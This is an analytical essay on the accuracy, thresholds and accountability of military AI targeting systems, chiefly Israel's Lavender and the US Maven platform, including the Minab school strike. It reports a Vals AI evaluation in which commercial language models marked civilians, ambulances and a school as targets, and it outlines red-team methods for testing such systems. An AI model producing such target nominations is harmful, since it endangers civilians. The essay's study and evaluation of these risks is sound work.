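The word "affiliation" could matter far more. Suppose that 60 of the 360 names the reviewers confirmed belonged to clerks and police officers with no military role. The precision for fighters would then be 75 per cent, and 9,250 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. A broad category also raises the base rate, which makes high precision easier to achieve. If Hamas has twice as many affiliates as fighters, a classifier with the same miss and false positive rates will be more precise at finding affiliates.

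The reported check covered only people Lavender had nominated, so it didn't measure how many militants the system had missed. It also couldn't show whether a correctly identified man would be in the house when the bomb fell, and the officers said that on several occasions the target wasn't.

The army could now run a better check by comparing Lavender's nominations with the 47,653 names in its database. Three people told The Washington Post that being named in Hamas files could raise a person's score, so the army would have to use only documents captured after Lavender made the nominations. Otherwise it would be using the same document both to nominate a man and to confirm the nomination. Outsiders can't make this comparison, and RUSI observes that they cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

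### The case for accepting a known rate

The officers who relied on Lavender defended it on statistical grounds. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and that even an officer who wasn't sure about a particular man knew the list was fine on the whole. B., the senior officer, had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said the machine "did it coldly". The military denies using Lavender as these officers describe, but it told The Washington Post that its tools in general had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

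Suppose analysts working without the software would wrongly nominate 20 per cent of the people on a list of 37,000, or 7,400 people. If the software is wrong about only 10 per cent, refusing to use it would put another 3,700 innocent people on the list, and it would not comfort their families that a human made the mistake.

A lower error rate can still harm more people if the list of targets grows. By Kochavi's figures, analysts produced 50 targets a year and the Gospel produced 100 a day. At those rates, analysts who were wrong 20 per cent of the time would make ten mistakes a year, while a machine that was wrong 10 per cent of the time would make ten a day. The argument that a lower error rate reduces harm holds only if the force would have nominated as many people without the machine. The officers' account suggests it would not have, since they say the army turned to software because it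 wanted tens of thousands of junior targets that its analysts could not produce.

### How often people are wrong

For a fair comparison, the force needs to know how often people make mistakes on the same task, but the public record contains no such figure for Israeli targeting. It does show that the human process changed when the software arrived. According to The Washington Post, analysts previously had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. Two people familiar with the programme said that at the start of the war, the army cut the requirement for Lavender's predictions from two pieces of human intelligence to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked without any corroboration.

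The software with those reduced checks should therefore be compared with analysts working under the full ones. A tool can improve an analyst's work and still leave the whole process less accurate if the force uses it as a reason to remove a check. The Post reports one direct comparison, an internal audit that found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. The audit did not cover Lavender. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who favours adopting such tools, called them a "game-changer" for pace but doubted that they had improved quality. RUSI likewise found that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

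B. had good reason to distrust soldiers' judgement. The army said one division had killed 200 "terrorists" in central Gaza's Netzarim Corridor, but only ten could be verified as Hamas operatives, according to a Haaretz investigation cited by +972 Magazine. A battalion in Rafah killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, though one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed. An intelligence source said that "people are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death."

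However, these soldiers were describing people they had already killed, in an army where a higher count meant greater success, according to a former military ombudsman. An analyst who checks a name before an attack has a different task and more time. Some of the 190 unverified dead may have been fighters whom nobody could identify. The cases show how badly people can do under pressure, but they don't provide the human error rate that B.'s argument depends on.

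His argument also undermines the evidence for the machine. People produced the 90 per cent figure by checking files about two weeks after 7 October. If grief made human judgement too unreliable to choose targets, it may also have made the same army's staff too unreliable to measure the machine's accuracy.

An officer usually sees the machine's answer before giving his own, so the choice is not simply between a person and a machine. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task in May 2025, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone than comparable members of the public to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. That suggests training can help, although volunteers taking a 12-minute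 survey are under far less pressure than officers in a wartime targeting room.

People can also be too suspicious of a machine. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it and shot the plane down. They also cite earlier research in which people made more errors of over-reliance when a tool was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers get very little practice at spotting a machine's errors when it is right nine times out of ten. B. similarly said that the checks shrank to a few seconds once officers saw that Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time.

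Kahn and colleagues think the reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. The Post, which they cite, reported that vetting a target could take from three minutes to five hours, but that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

A force could compare human and machine error rates using several hundred old files on people whose status it has since established from separate evidence. Analysts would judge some files unaided and others with the machine's score visible, and the machine would classify every file without human input. The analysts should have the same time and standard of proof as in a real operation. Their mistakes on the unaided files would give the human error rate, and the files with visible scores would show how often the score led a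 careful analyst to abandon a correct answer.

### Errors with a common cause

If mistakes are independent, the number of them on a large list is predictable. With 37,000 names and a 10 per cent chance of error on each, the number of wrong names will almost always fall within about 120 of 3,700. But errors often arise together. One wrong assumption about an occupation or one faulty set of phone records can put hundreds of innocent people on a list. A random sample will still give the right average error rate for the list it came from, but it is a poor guide to the next list, which may contain none of these clusters or several.

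Human reviewers who rely on the same phone records as the machine will miss many of the same errors. A former senior Israeli official told the Post that commanders weren't informed whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources: "Everything was treated as the same." A commander in that position can't tell whether two reports that agree are based on independent evidence.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes an American strike that killed nearly 200 civilians at a school in Minab, Iran, to what appears to have been faulty historical data. It classes this as human error, not machine error. The distinction matters for deciding who is accountable, but it doesn't help a force choose between analysts and software, because an out-of-date record can mislead both.

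### When the population changes

A measured error rate also goes out of date. Suppose Lavender's miss rate and false positive rate stay the same while the share of militants in the population falls from about 2 per cent to 1. The system will nominate about half as many militants but about the same number of people who aren't militants, so precision will drop from 90 to 81 per cent. A force that kills or captures many of the fighters it is looking for, then scans the remaining population again, should expect a larger share of the people on its new lists to be wrongly nominated.

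The false positive rate can change even faster. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyses a system that monitors 1,000 traits and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each trait, and so matches five on average. The chance of matching 15 specific traits chosen in advance is about one in 30 decillion. But because the system flags a match on any 15, an innocent person has about a 0.02 per cent chance of being flagged, which means about 226 false alerts in a city of one million innocent people.

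If war raises the chance of each match from 0.5 per cent to 0.6, the same formula gives about 1,400 false alerts. An increase of one fifth in the chance of a match thus produces a sixfold increase in the number of innocent people flagged. Neither SKYNET nor Lavender is known to count matches in this way, and a trained classifier can give some traits less weight than others. But any system that nominates only people with extreme scores can have the same problem, because a small shift in everyone's behaviour can multiply the number of people at the extreme.

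### Whether a list can justify an attack on one man

Suppose a force has ten files and knows that nine belong to fighters and one to a baker. It could identify the baker by reading them. If a 90 per cent average were enough to justify an attack, the force could attack all ten men without opening a file. Most people would object that the baker would die because nobody looked, and that objection would still hold if the average were more accurate.

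The Israeli military does not defend attacking people on the strength of an average, since it maintains that its analysts examine each target individually.

A defender of the statistical argument can reply that all evidence is uncertain, including evidence about a particular man. A Just Security article supports part of this reply, finding no particular reason for the law to treat a program like SKYNET as inherently different from an informant, who may also be wrong. But the article adds that membership of a suspect network, the kind of result such programs produce, is not enough by itself to make someone a lawful target. The weight people give the result matters, as does what else they could feasibly find out. If an analyst has checked each file, the remaining error rate reflects the limits of what the force can know, but if nobody has checked, part of it comes from the force's choice not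 to do that work.

One intelligence source said that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target". The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock early in the war. If all of them had worked 12-hour shifts on nothing but Lavender's nominations, they could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 files and finished in a little over ten days. At five hours a file, the longest time the Post mentions, they would have needed about seven weeks. The real centre had other work, and delay is also dangerous, because a fighter who stays free for another week may kill someone. But if reading each file for an hour had caught only half of the errors, it would have taken 1,850 people off the list, one for every 20 hours of analysts' time.

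## Systems with no single threshold: combined platforms and language models

SKYNET's slides and the testimony about Lavender each describe a single model with one ranking, so a critic can ask about its labels, features and threshold in turn. The Maven Smart System, which the United States used in its 2026 war with Iran, is harder to question in this way because it combines the output of many sensors, databases and models on a single map. It also includes a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and often images, to respond to written requests. Each part has its own hidden choices, and no single score determines what the platform puts forward.

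### What Maven combines

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the platform's computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. A user selects a box, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and can order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to do this work in "about eight or nine systems".

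The best-known figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says more than 179 data feeds now flow into Maven, and that it could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS traces the figure of 179 to 2024 and to US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS the number has grown a lot since. The fivefold increase has weaker support. CSIS attributes it to an anonymous official quoted in Manson's book, so both accounts may well go back to one person. The officials CSIS quotes by name praise the platform's speed, but none gives a daily total or an error rate.

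Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little information about why the machine had flagged each target. One man's experience can't show how common the habit is. CSIS, by contrast, says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS doesn't report how often either group picked the wrong target.

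### Where the labels, features and threshold have gone

The vision models learned from labelled images, and the language model learned from web pages, books and code. The person looking at the map has seen neither set of examples. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) criticise the debate about military uses of such general-purpose models for concentrating on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglecting surveillance and targeting. According to Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024), they argue that bad data in these models would make civilians more likely to become targets.

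A language model has no list of features to examine either. It will give reasons if a user asks, but those reasons are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the answer.

A combined platform has several thresholds, and some of them don't look like thresholds. One is the rule for combining models. Suppose ten detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of civilian buildings, and their errors are independent. In a city with 10,000 civilian buildings, a platform that displays every building flagged by at least one detector will display 956 of them. If it requires at least two detectors to flag a building, it will display 43, but it will also miss more real targets. And 43 is the best case, because two detectors that rely on the same old map will make the same errors wherever the map is wrong.

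Staff time can also set the threshold. Suppose the platform ranks 5,000 candidates a day and 50 analysts have ten hours each to review them. At half an hour per file, they get through the top 1,000, so the threshold is the score of the thousandth candidate. If their commander orders them to review all 5,000, each file gets six minutes, and the order has lowered the threshold and weakened the review without mentioning either.

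A commentary in War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure assumes a single reviewer who started from nothing that morning, but a real staff works in parallel and prepares many targets long before a war. The article is more persuasive about what it calls the "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. A commander who rejects a bad nomination still can't restore a better option that the ranking left out.

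With a language model, the wording of the request partly serves as a threshold. "Mark the military targets in this image" implies that there are some, while "Are there any military targets in this image?" does not.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and by 2018 it had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

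The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and it was among those Maven recommended for the first day. An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

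In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Semafor, March 2026), Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed the strike on the people who compile target lists over many years. RUSI also classed the strike as human error. Accounts of the language model's role differ. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude chose the school.

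The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times attributed part of the failure to software. They said some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The military's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for this work, cutting Central Command's team from ten people to one. The officials also blamed a decision not to involve the specialists in planning.

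These accounts are compatible. The nomination depended on the assumptions that the site was still what its entry called it and that someone else was checking this. Some staff left the check to the software, while the company considered it the government's job. The CIA's Primer includes a relevant question, whether an assumption could have been true in the past but is less so now.

The entry would still have been wrong without the AI, and an officer with a paper list would have nominated the same building. A language model asked to summarise the file would have repeated that it was a Revolutionary Guard facility, and a classifier trained on the entry would have learned to treat a walled yard with a football pitch as a sign of a naval base. If 1 per cent of the sites on a target list change use each year, about 68 of every 1,000 entries left unchecked for seven years will be out of date, and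 no model can identify them without newer information. The maximum time between checks is therefore a threshold too, and a force can set it without understanding the software.

Palantir has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies. It could help where two connected records conflict, but it couldn't have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected the system that held the note.

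The Pentagon has published no findings. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while a spokesperson said it was still under way. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. In September 2026, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report isn't binding, and the Pentagon declined to comment on it.

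### Commercial models and the same school

Albergotti wrote that AI would be unlikely to make the Minab error, because it could compare satellite images or search the internet. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published on 17 November 2026, describes an experiment that is relevant to part of that claim. Jaff and Ozerov of Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models, gave commercial models three kinds of task. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, gives the number of models as 14. The models included products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

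In the first task, the models marked targets in images from attack and observation drones. Most of the images showed a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers built it in 3D, with soldiers, civilians, reporters, ambulances and medics, and photographed it from almost 200 positions. In the second task, the models reported whether people were visible below a drone. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the models were then shown the result. Most models continued after being shown casualties. In the third task, the models marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab. Albeu dates these images to 2024 and 2025, years after the walls were built.

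When the researchers simply asked for targets in the drone images, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6 per cent of responses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in 79 per cent. Many of the marks were on soldiers and vehicles, so these percentages aren't error rates. But Vals AI found that models also often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In one scene, Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

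Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school in 22 of 32 plain trials (69 per cent), according to IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed*. That was double the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked it. A model may therefore fail to recognise a school even in a recent image. OpenAI's models may be better at telling schools from bases, or they may mark fewer buildings of any kind. We would need to know how often each model marked the real military buildings next door to tell which explanation is right.

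Vals AI says it did not evaluate targeting accuracy, compliance with the laws of war or performance in real American military workflows. The satellite test covered one site, and with only 32 trials, even the rate for that site could be anywhere from about half to four-fifths. The models were commercial versions, which may differ from those that companies supply to armed forces. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that the study assesses image recognition, not Claude's competence or involvement in any real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The company also called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building further safeguards. Inside Maven, a model might have a map that marks the school, or a database entry that lists it as a naval facility, and the study can't show which the model would follow.

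Vals AI didn't ask the models to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. The models were much more willing to supply information that someone else would use to decide. *Testing the Limits* (Dorsey, 2026) argues that the limits AI companies advertise have the same gap. Those limits focus on weapons that act without any human, which draws attention away from the tools that help people select and rank targets today.

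Vals AI's researchers consider general-purpose models too slow for most real-time targeting, according to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*. They see a more immediate risk in people using these models to label combat video in bulk as training data for other systems. An ambulance wrongly labeled as a target would then become a positive example for a new classifier, and the label would not show that no person had looked at it.

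### When the model changes underneath the user

NDTV also reports that the results changed between model versions. In the satellite test, Claude Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025, picked out a target in 6 per cent of its answers, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. The figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. The researchers link the rise in Claude's figure to a document on how the model should behave, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and which dropped an earlier emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, though much else can change between two versions of a model. If they are right, Anthropic changed how many places the model puts forward by rewriting a text unrelated to any particular target list.

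For a military user, an update like that is equivalent to a large change in the threshold, and it can happen without anyone in the force approving or noticing it. The Pentagon faces a bigger change. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, it ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from the products they use in its work, and CSIS reports that it is unclear which models will replace Claude in Maven. Staff can infer little about the new model from results they obtained with the old one.

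### Which questions still work

An outsider or a red team can still draw a random sample of nominations and have people establish the status of each from separate evidence. They can then estimate the list's precision without examining the software. They can also still ask how the harm of a wrongful nomination compares with that of a miss, because the question concerns the list rather than the system that produced it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes a similar approach to language models acting as agents in simulated conflicts. Its measures include a civilian target rate and a rate for dual-use targets, which serve both civilian and military purposes.

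The team can't inspect a language model's training data, so to answer questions about labels and features it has to give the model sites of known status and observe what changes the answer. The table shows an invented test of the two requests quoted earlier, on 60 military and 140 civilian sites.

| Request | Military sites marked | Civilian sites marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are there any military targets in this image?" | 45 | 5 | 90% |
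| "Mark the military targets in this image" | 51 | 34 | 60% |

With the second wording, the model finds six more military sites but wrongly marks 29 more civilian ones, so only 17 per cent of the extra marks are correct. The team should repeat each request several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question, and the team would otherwise mistake that variation for an effect of the wording.

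The model should mark the same sites however the request is worded, but its marks should sometimes change with the date of the image. The team can show it images of sites from before and after they changed use. If it marks a barracks just as often after the building has become a school, it is probably responding to something other than the building's use, such as the base next door. Cropping the base out of the image would test that.

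In a combined platform, the team can disconnect one feed and see which nominations disappear, which is equivalent to removing a feature. It should trace each piece of evidence for the remaining nominations to its origin and date, since five feeds may all repeat one entry from 2016. The team can also plant errors in a test copy of the database, such as a known clinic listed as a barracks, and follow them through the process. If a planted error reaches the final list, the team should ask everyone who handled it who they had expected to catch it.

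## Who sets the labels, thresholds and error limits

In the village example, a lawyer would decide what counts as membership of the armed group, a data scientist would choose trips and calls as signs of membership, and an operations officer would set the threshold at 70. If the force then killed the taxi driver, each could blame someone else. The lawyer could say that they had approved attacks on members, and the driver wasn't one. The data scientist could say that they had only ranked phones, and the officer could say that they had assumed the ranking was sound.

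Dividing the work makes sense because few lawyers can tune a model and a programmer shouldn't decide whom an army may kill. But someone has to be responsible for the combined effect of the labels, thresholds and error limits. Neither the testimony from Israel nor the published American rules identify anyone with that responsibility.

### Who made the choices in Israel

The definition of a target changed first. According to the officers' testimony in the AI Incident Database, the Israeli army used to reserve the term "human target" for senior militants. Under the rules of its International Law Department, it could kill these men at home even if civilians were nearby. After 7 October 2023, the army applied the term to every operative in Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank. One officer, A., thought it clearly lawful to attack any Hamas soldier, though he objected to the number of civilians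 the army was willing to kill in such attacks. The change turned a list of a few dozen names, which analysts could investigate one at a time, into a list of tens of thousands. The officers say this is why the army turned to automation. They don't name the person who widened the definition.

Data scientists then had to translate "operative" into labels and features. The Washington Post reported, in an investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Unit 8200's leaders debated whether to hire data-mining firms such as Palantir and decided to build their own software. If the team labelled civil defence workers as operatives in the training data, as one source alleges, it widened the category again, beyond what the army had decided. The published testimony does not show whether a lawyer ever looked at those labels.

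The evidence on the threshold is the remark by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". By "we" he could have meant his own staff or the military as a whole. In +972's English text, the journalists added the explanation "at which to attack a target" in square brackets. The remark shows that people choose a threshold for a tool like Lavender, but not who they are or whether a score above it led to an attack or only to a review of the file. B., the officer who described attacking "at a lower threshold" on slow days, spoke of pressure from above but didn't say whose permission he needed.

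No one is named as responsible for the acceptable error rate either. About two weeks into the war, the sources say, "the army" approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists because a manual check had found them 90 per cent accurate. From then on, officers had to treat a nomination more or less as an order. It is unclear whether anyone had chosen 90 per cent as the pass mark before the check. If nobody had, the army accepted the error rate it measured without first setting a limit.

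The date of the approval is also uncertain. Another officer, E., said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale for no more than about two weeks, and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he is right, the approval came just as the bombing it was meant to speed up was ending. But the officers may have been describing different units, since RUSI notes that targeting procedures probably differed between sectors and commanders. In that case, the army may never have had a single setting for all its units.

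The military says an analyst examines every target independently, which would make the decision the analyst's. It also says the analyst applies its directives, but it doesn't quote them, so outsiders can't tell whether the directives specify a minimum score, a maximum error rate or the evidence an analyst needs.

### From two pieces of human intelligence to one

At least one rule about evidence, written or customary, required human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction. The Post reported that the number of pieces required fell from two to one at the start of the war, and that some troops attacked with none.

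One insider said the first reduction, which cut the work in half, was "okay, because it's war", but "then they sometimes cut all the work." He had a point about the first reduction, since informants are scarce and the list was far longer than in any earlier war. But the rule worked much like a threshold, because it determined how strong the case against a man had to be before the army could attack him. A force that relaxes the rule should expect more wrongful attacks, just as it would if it lowered the threshold score.

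A two-source rule is a weaker check if the sources don't have to be independent. For the older target bank, a list of approved targets with their coordinates, the two sources had to be independent and analysts had to keep the information up to date. The Post describes the Lavender rule as requiring two pieces of human intelligence but doesn't say they had to be independent. Two reports from one informant would satisfy a rule worded that way, although the second would add very little if the informant was wrong.

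The Post doesn't identify who relaxed the rule. It also isn't known whether that person checked with the data scientists, who might have set a higher threshold if they had known analysts would do less.

### Twelve hundred names in one day

Before a man on Lavender's list could be bombed, someone had to enter his name into tracking software such as Where's Daddy?, which alerted a targeting officer when he came home. In the first two weeks, the sources said, officers entered several thousand people: members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. Later they added everyone Lavender had marked.

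One source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he said. He also said that such decisions were not made at high levels. His word is the only evidence for this, though he had little reason to invent something that reflects badly on him.

If a tenth of Lavender's nominations were wrong, about 120 of those 1,200 people were not militants. By moving names from one list to another, a fairly junior officer decided how many of the system's errors could lead to an attack on a family home. An auditor who compared Lavender's settings before and after that day would have found no difference, because the officer hadn't changed the labels, features or threshold.

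A missing rule can have the same effect. One source said Lavender marked some minors because, although operatives were normally over 17, "that was not a condition". Programmers could easily have added an age limit if someone had decided there should be one.

### Limits on civilian deaths

Armed forces already have a way to make a specific officer responsible for a number. General Peter Gersten, a senior officer in the American-led campaign against Islamic State, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians departed from normal procedure. He needed special permission for it from the head of US Central Command. For a strike on a low-level enemy commander, the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero.

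The Israeli army also set limits on civilian deaths, but it changed them. B. said that the army allowed 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first week, then five, and then raised the number again. According to RUSI, a commander could exceed the limit for a high-value target only with a superior's approval.

These limits count only bystanders. The man the software nominates is the intended target, so the estimate of civilian deaths doesn't include him even if he is an electrician with no link to Hamas. If he dies alone, the strike appears to have killed no civilians. A force could apply the same procedure to mistaken identity, for instance by requiring a regional commander to approve any list on which more than 5 per cent of the names are likely to be wrong.

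A limit can be wrong even when someone is clearly responsible for it. A. said that under the fixed limits "the principle of proportionality did not exist" in practice. RUSI suspects that legal advice may sometimes have amounted to checking whether the predicted deaths fell within the permitted figure. Still, an investigator can ask a general to defend a limit of 15 deaths. To defend a limit on wrongful nominations, the general would also need to know how many had occurred. RUSI notes the claim that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants, which would make wrongful nominations harder to count.

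### What the American rules assign

The main American rule in this area is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It doesn't apply to "systems that are not weapon systems", which may include software that produces a list of names.

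The rules for such software depend on how the Pentagon classifies it. If officials treat it as part of a semi-autonomous weapon system, its developers must meet the directive's requirements for design and testing. But they don't need the senior review required for most autonomous weapons, in which three top officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. If officials decide the software isn't part of a weapon system at all, the directive sets no requirements for it.

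Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon still thinks of the drone or missile as the weapon, even though software increasingly selects the targets. They want the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". That condition would still exclude a classifier that nominates targets, because an officer approves each one, even if he spends only 20 seconds on it.

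The directive assigns detailed duties for the weapons it does cover. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which is the closest the directive comes to making someone responsible for acceptable error. The armed services must design and test their systems and arrange legal reviews, including reviews of modifications. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer monitors the AI inside the weapons. But the directive's list of responsibilities doesn't mention training labels or the score at which a system nominates someone.

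The directive also addresses "unintended engagements", which suggests a weapon that attacks something its operator didn't mean to attack. A missile that destroys the house an officer aimed it at has worked properly, even if he got the wrong man's address from a classifier.

An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, intended targets or operating environment change so much that it falls outside the original approval. Adding foot soldiers to a list of commanders would arguably require a new review, but lowering a threshold from 80 to 75 might not. Semi-autonomous systems don't go through this review at all. The services must still test "any changes to the system" after the initial operational tests. But if the designers have made the threshold adjustable by operators, the operators may well regard adjusting it as ordinary use rather than a change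 to the system.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) then gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline has passed and no revised text appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it.

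The memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. That should prevent a supplier from quietly replacing a model with one that marks far more buildings as targets. The memorandum doesn't specify who in the government must compare the two models' target lists before approving the change.

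The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It doesn't cover wrongful nominations abroad, so it is narrower than Bondar and Mande suggest when they cite the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command. Another clause requires AI systems to be lawful and reliable, but the memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required", so somebody still has to decide what error rate to require. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, which may contain rules that outsiders can't see.

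Some evidence suggests that Pentagon staff don't always follow the guidance they already have. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

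Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a 2021 memo that the director of the review said is "not a department instruction". But a force that doesn't monitor a system in use won't notice when somebody changes a setting. This problem is becoming more pressing because the Pentagon declared in January 2026 that it would become an "'AI-first' warfighting force".

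The table compares the Israeli accounts with the responsibilities listed in the American directive.

| Choice | Israel, according to published accounts | Directive 3000.09, for weapons it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be attacked | The army widened the category after 7 October; no name is public | Commanders and operators, within the law of war and rules of engagement |
| Labels and features | The military's data scientists | The service developing the system, as part of its general duty to design and test it |
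| Threshold | Unclear; officers reportedly lowered it on slow days | No specific owner |
| Acceptable error | "The army", about two weeks into the war | The under secretary for research and engineering oversees minimum standards |
| Corroboration | Unclear; the requirement reportedly fell from two pieces to one | No specific owner |

### Why separate approvals can miss the combined effect

Suppose a classifier nominates 1,000 men, of whom 750 are fighters. The force attacks a man only if two human sources independently report that he is a fighter. Each source recognizes nine in ten of the fighters but mistakes one in five of the other men for fighters.

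An intelligence chief now proposes to require only one report. An operations officer proposes to lower the threshold, which would add another 1,000 names, 55 per cent of them correct. The table shows how many men would pass the checks under each combination.

| | Two reports required | One report required |
|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 608 fighters, 10 others | 675 fighters, 50 others |
| Lower threshold | 1,053 fighters, 28 others | 1,170 fighters, 140 others |

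The intelligence chief assumes that the threshold will stay where it is and calculates that his change will expose 40 more innocent men to attack. The operations officer assumes that analysts will still need two reports and calculates that lowering the threshold will expose 18 more. The two figures add up to 58, but making both changes exposes 130 more. Neither calculation includes the other 72 men, who are exposed because the lower threshold sends nearly three times as many innocent men to a check that now lets through five times as large a share of them.

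Neither officer has lied or miscalculated. The lawyer approved the attacks on the understanding that analysts would find two reports, but may not hear about either change. The data scientists can truthfully say that the model has not changed.

According to the anonymous sources, the Israeli army relaxed the corroboration rule at the start of the war and lowered the threshold on slow days. There is no public evidence that anyone worked out the combined effect of the two changes, though an internal assessment could exist.

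Even if the commander who orders an attack is responsible for all of it, he can answer for a setting only if he knows about it, and senior Israeli commanders weren't told which recommendations came from an algorithm. According to the Post, an analyst could click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but a former official doubted that the person preparing the commanders' reports always knew which ones did. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

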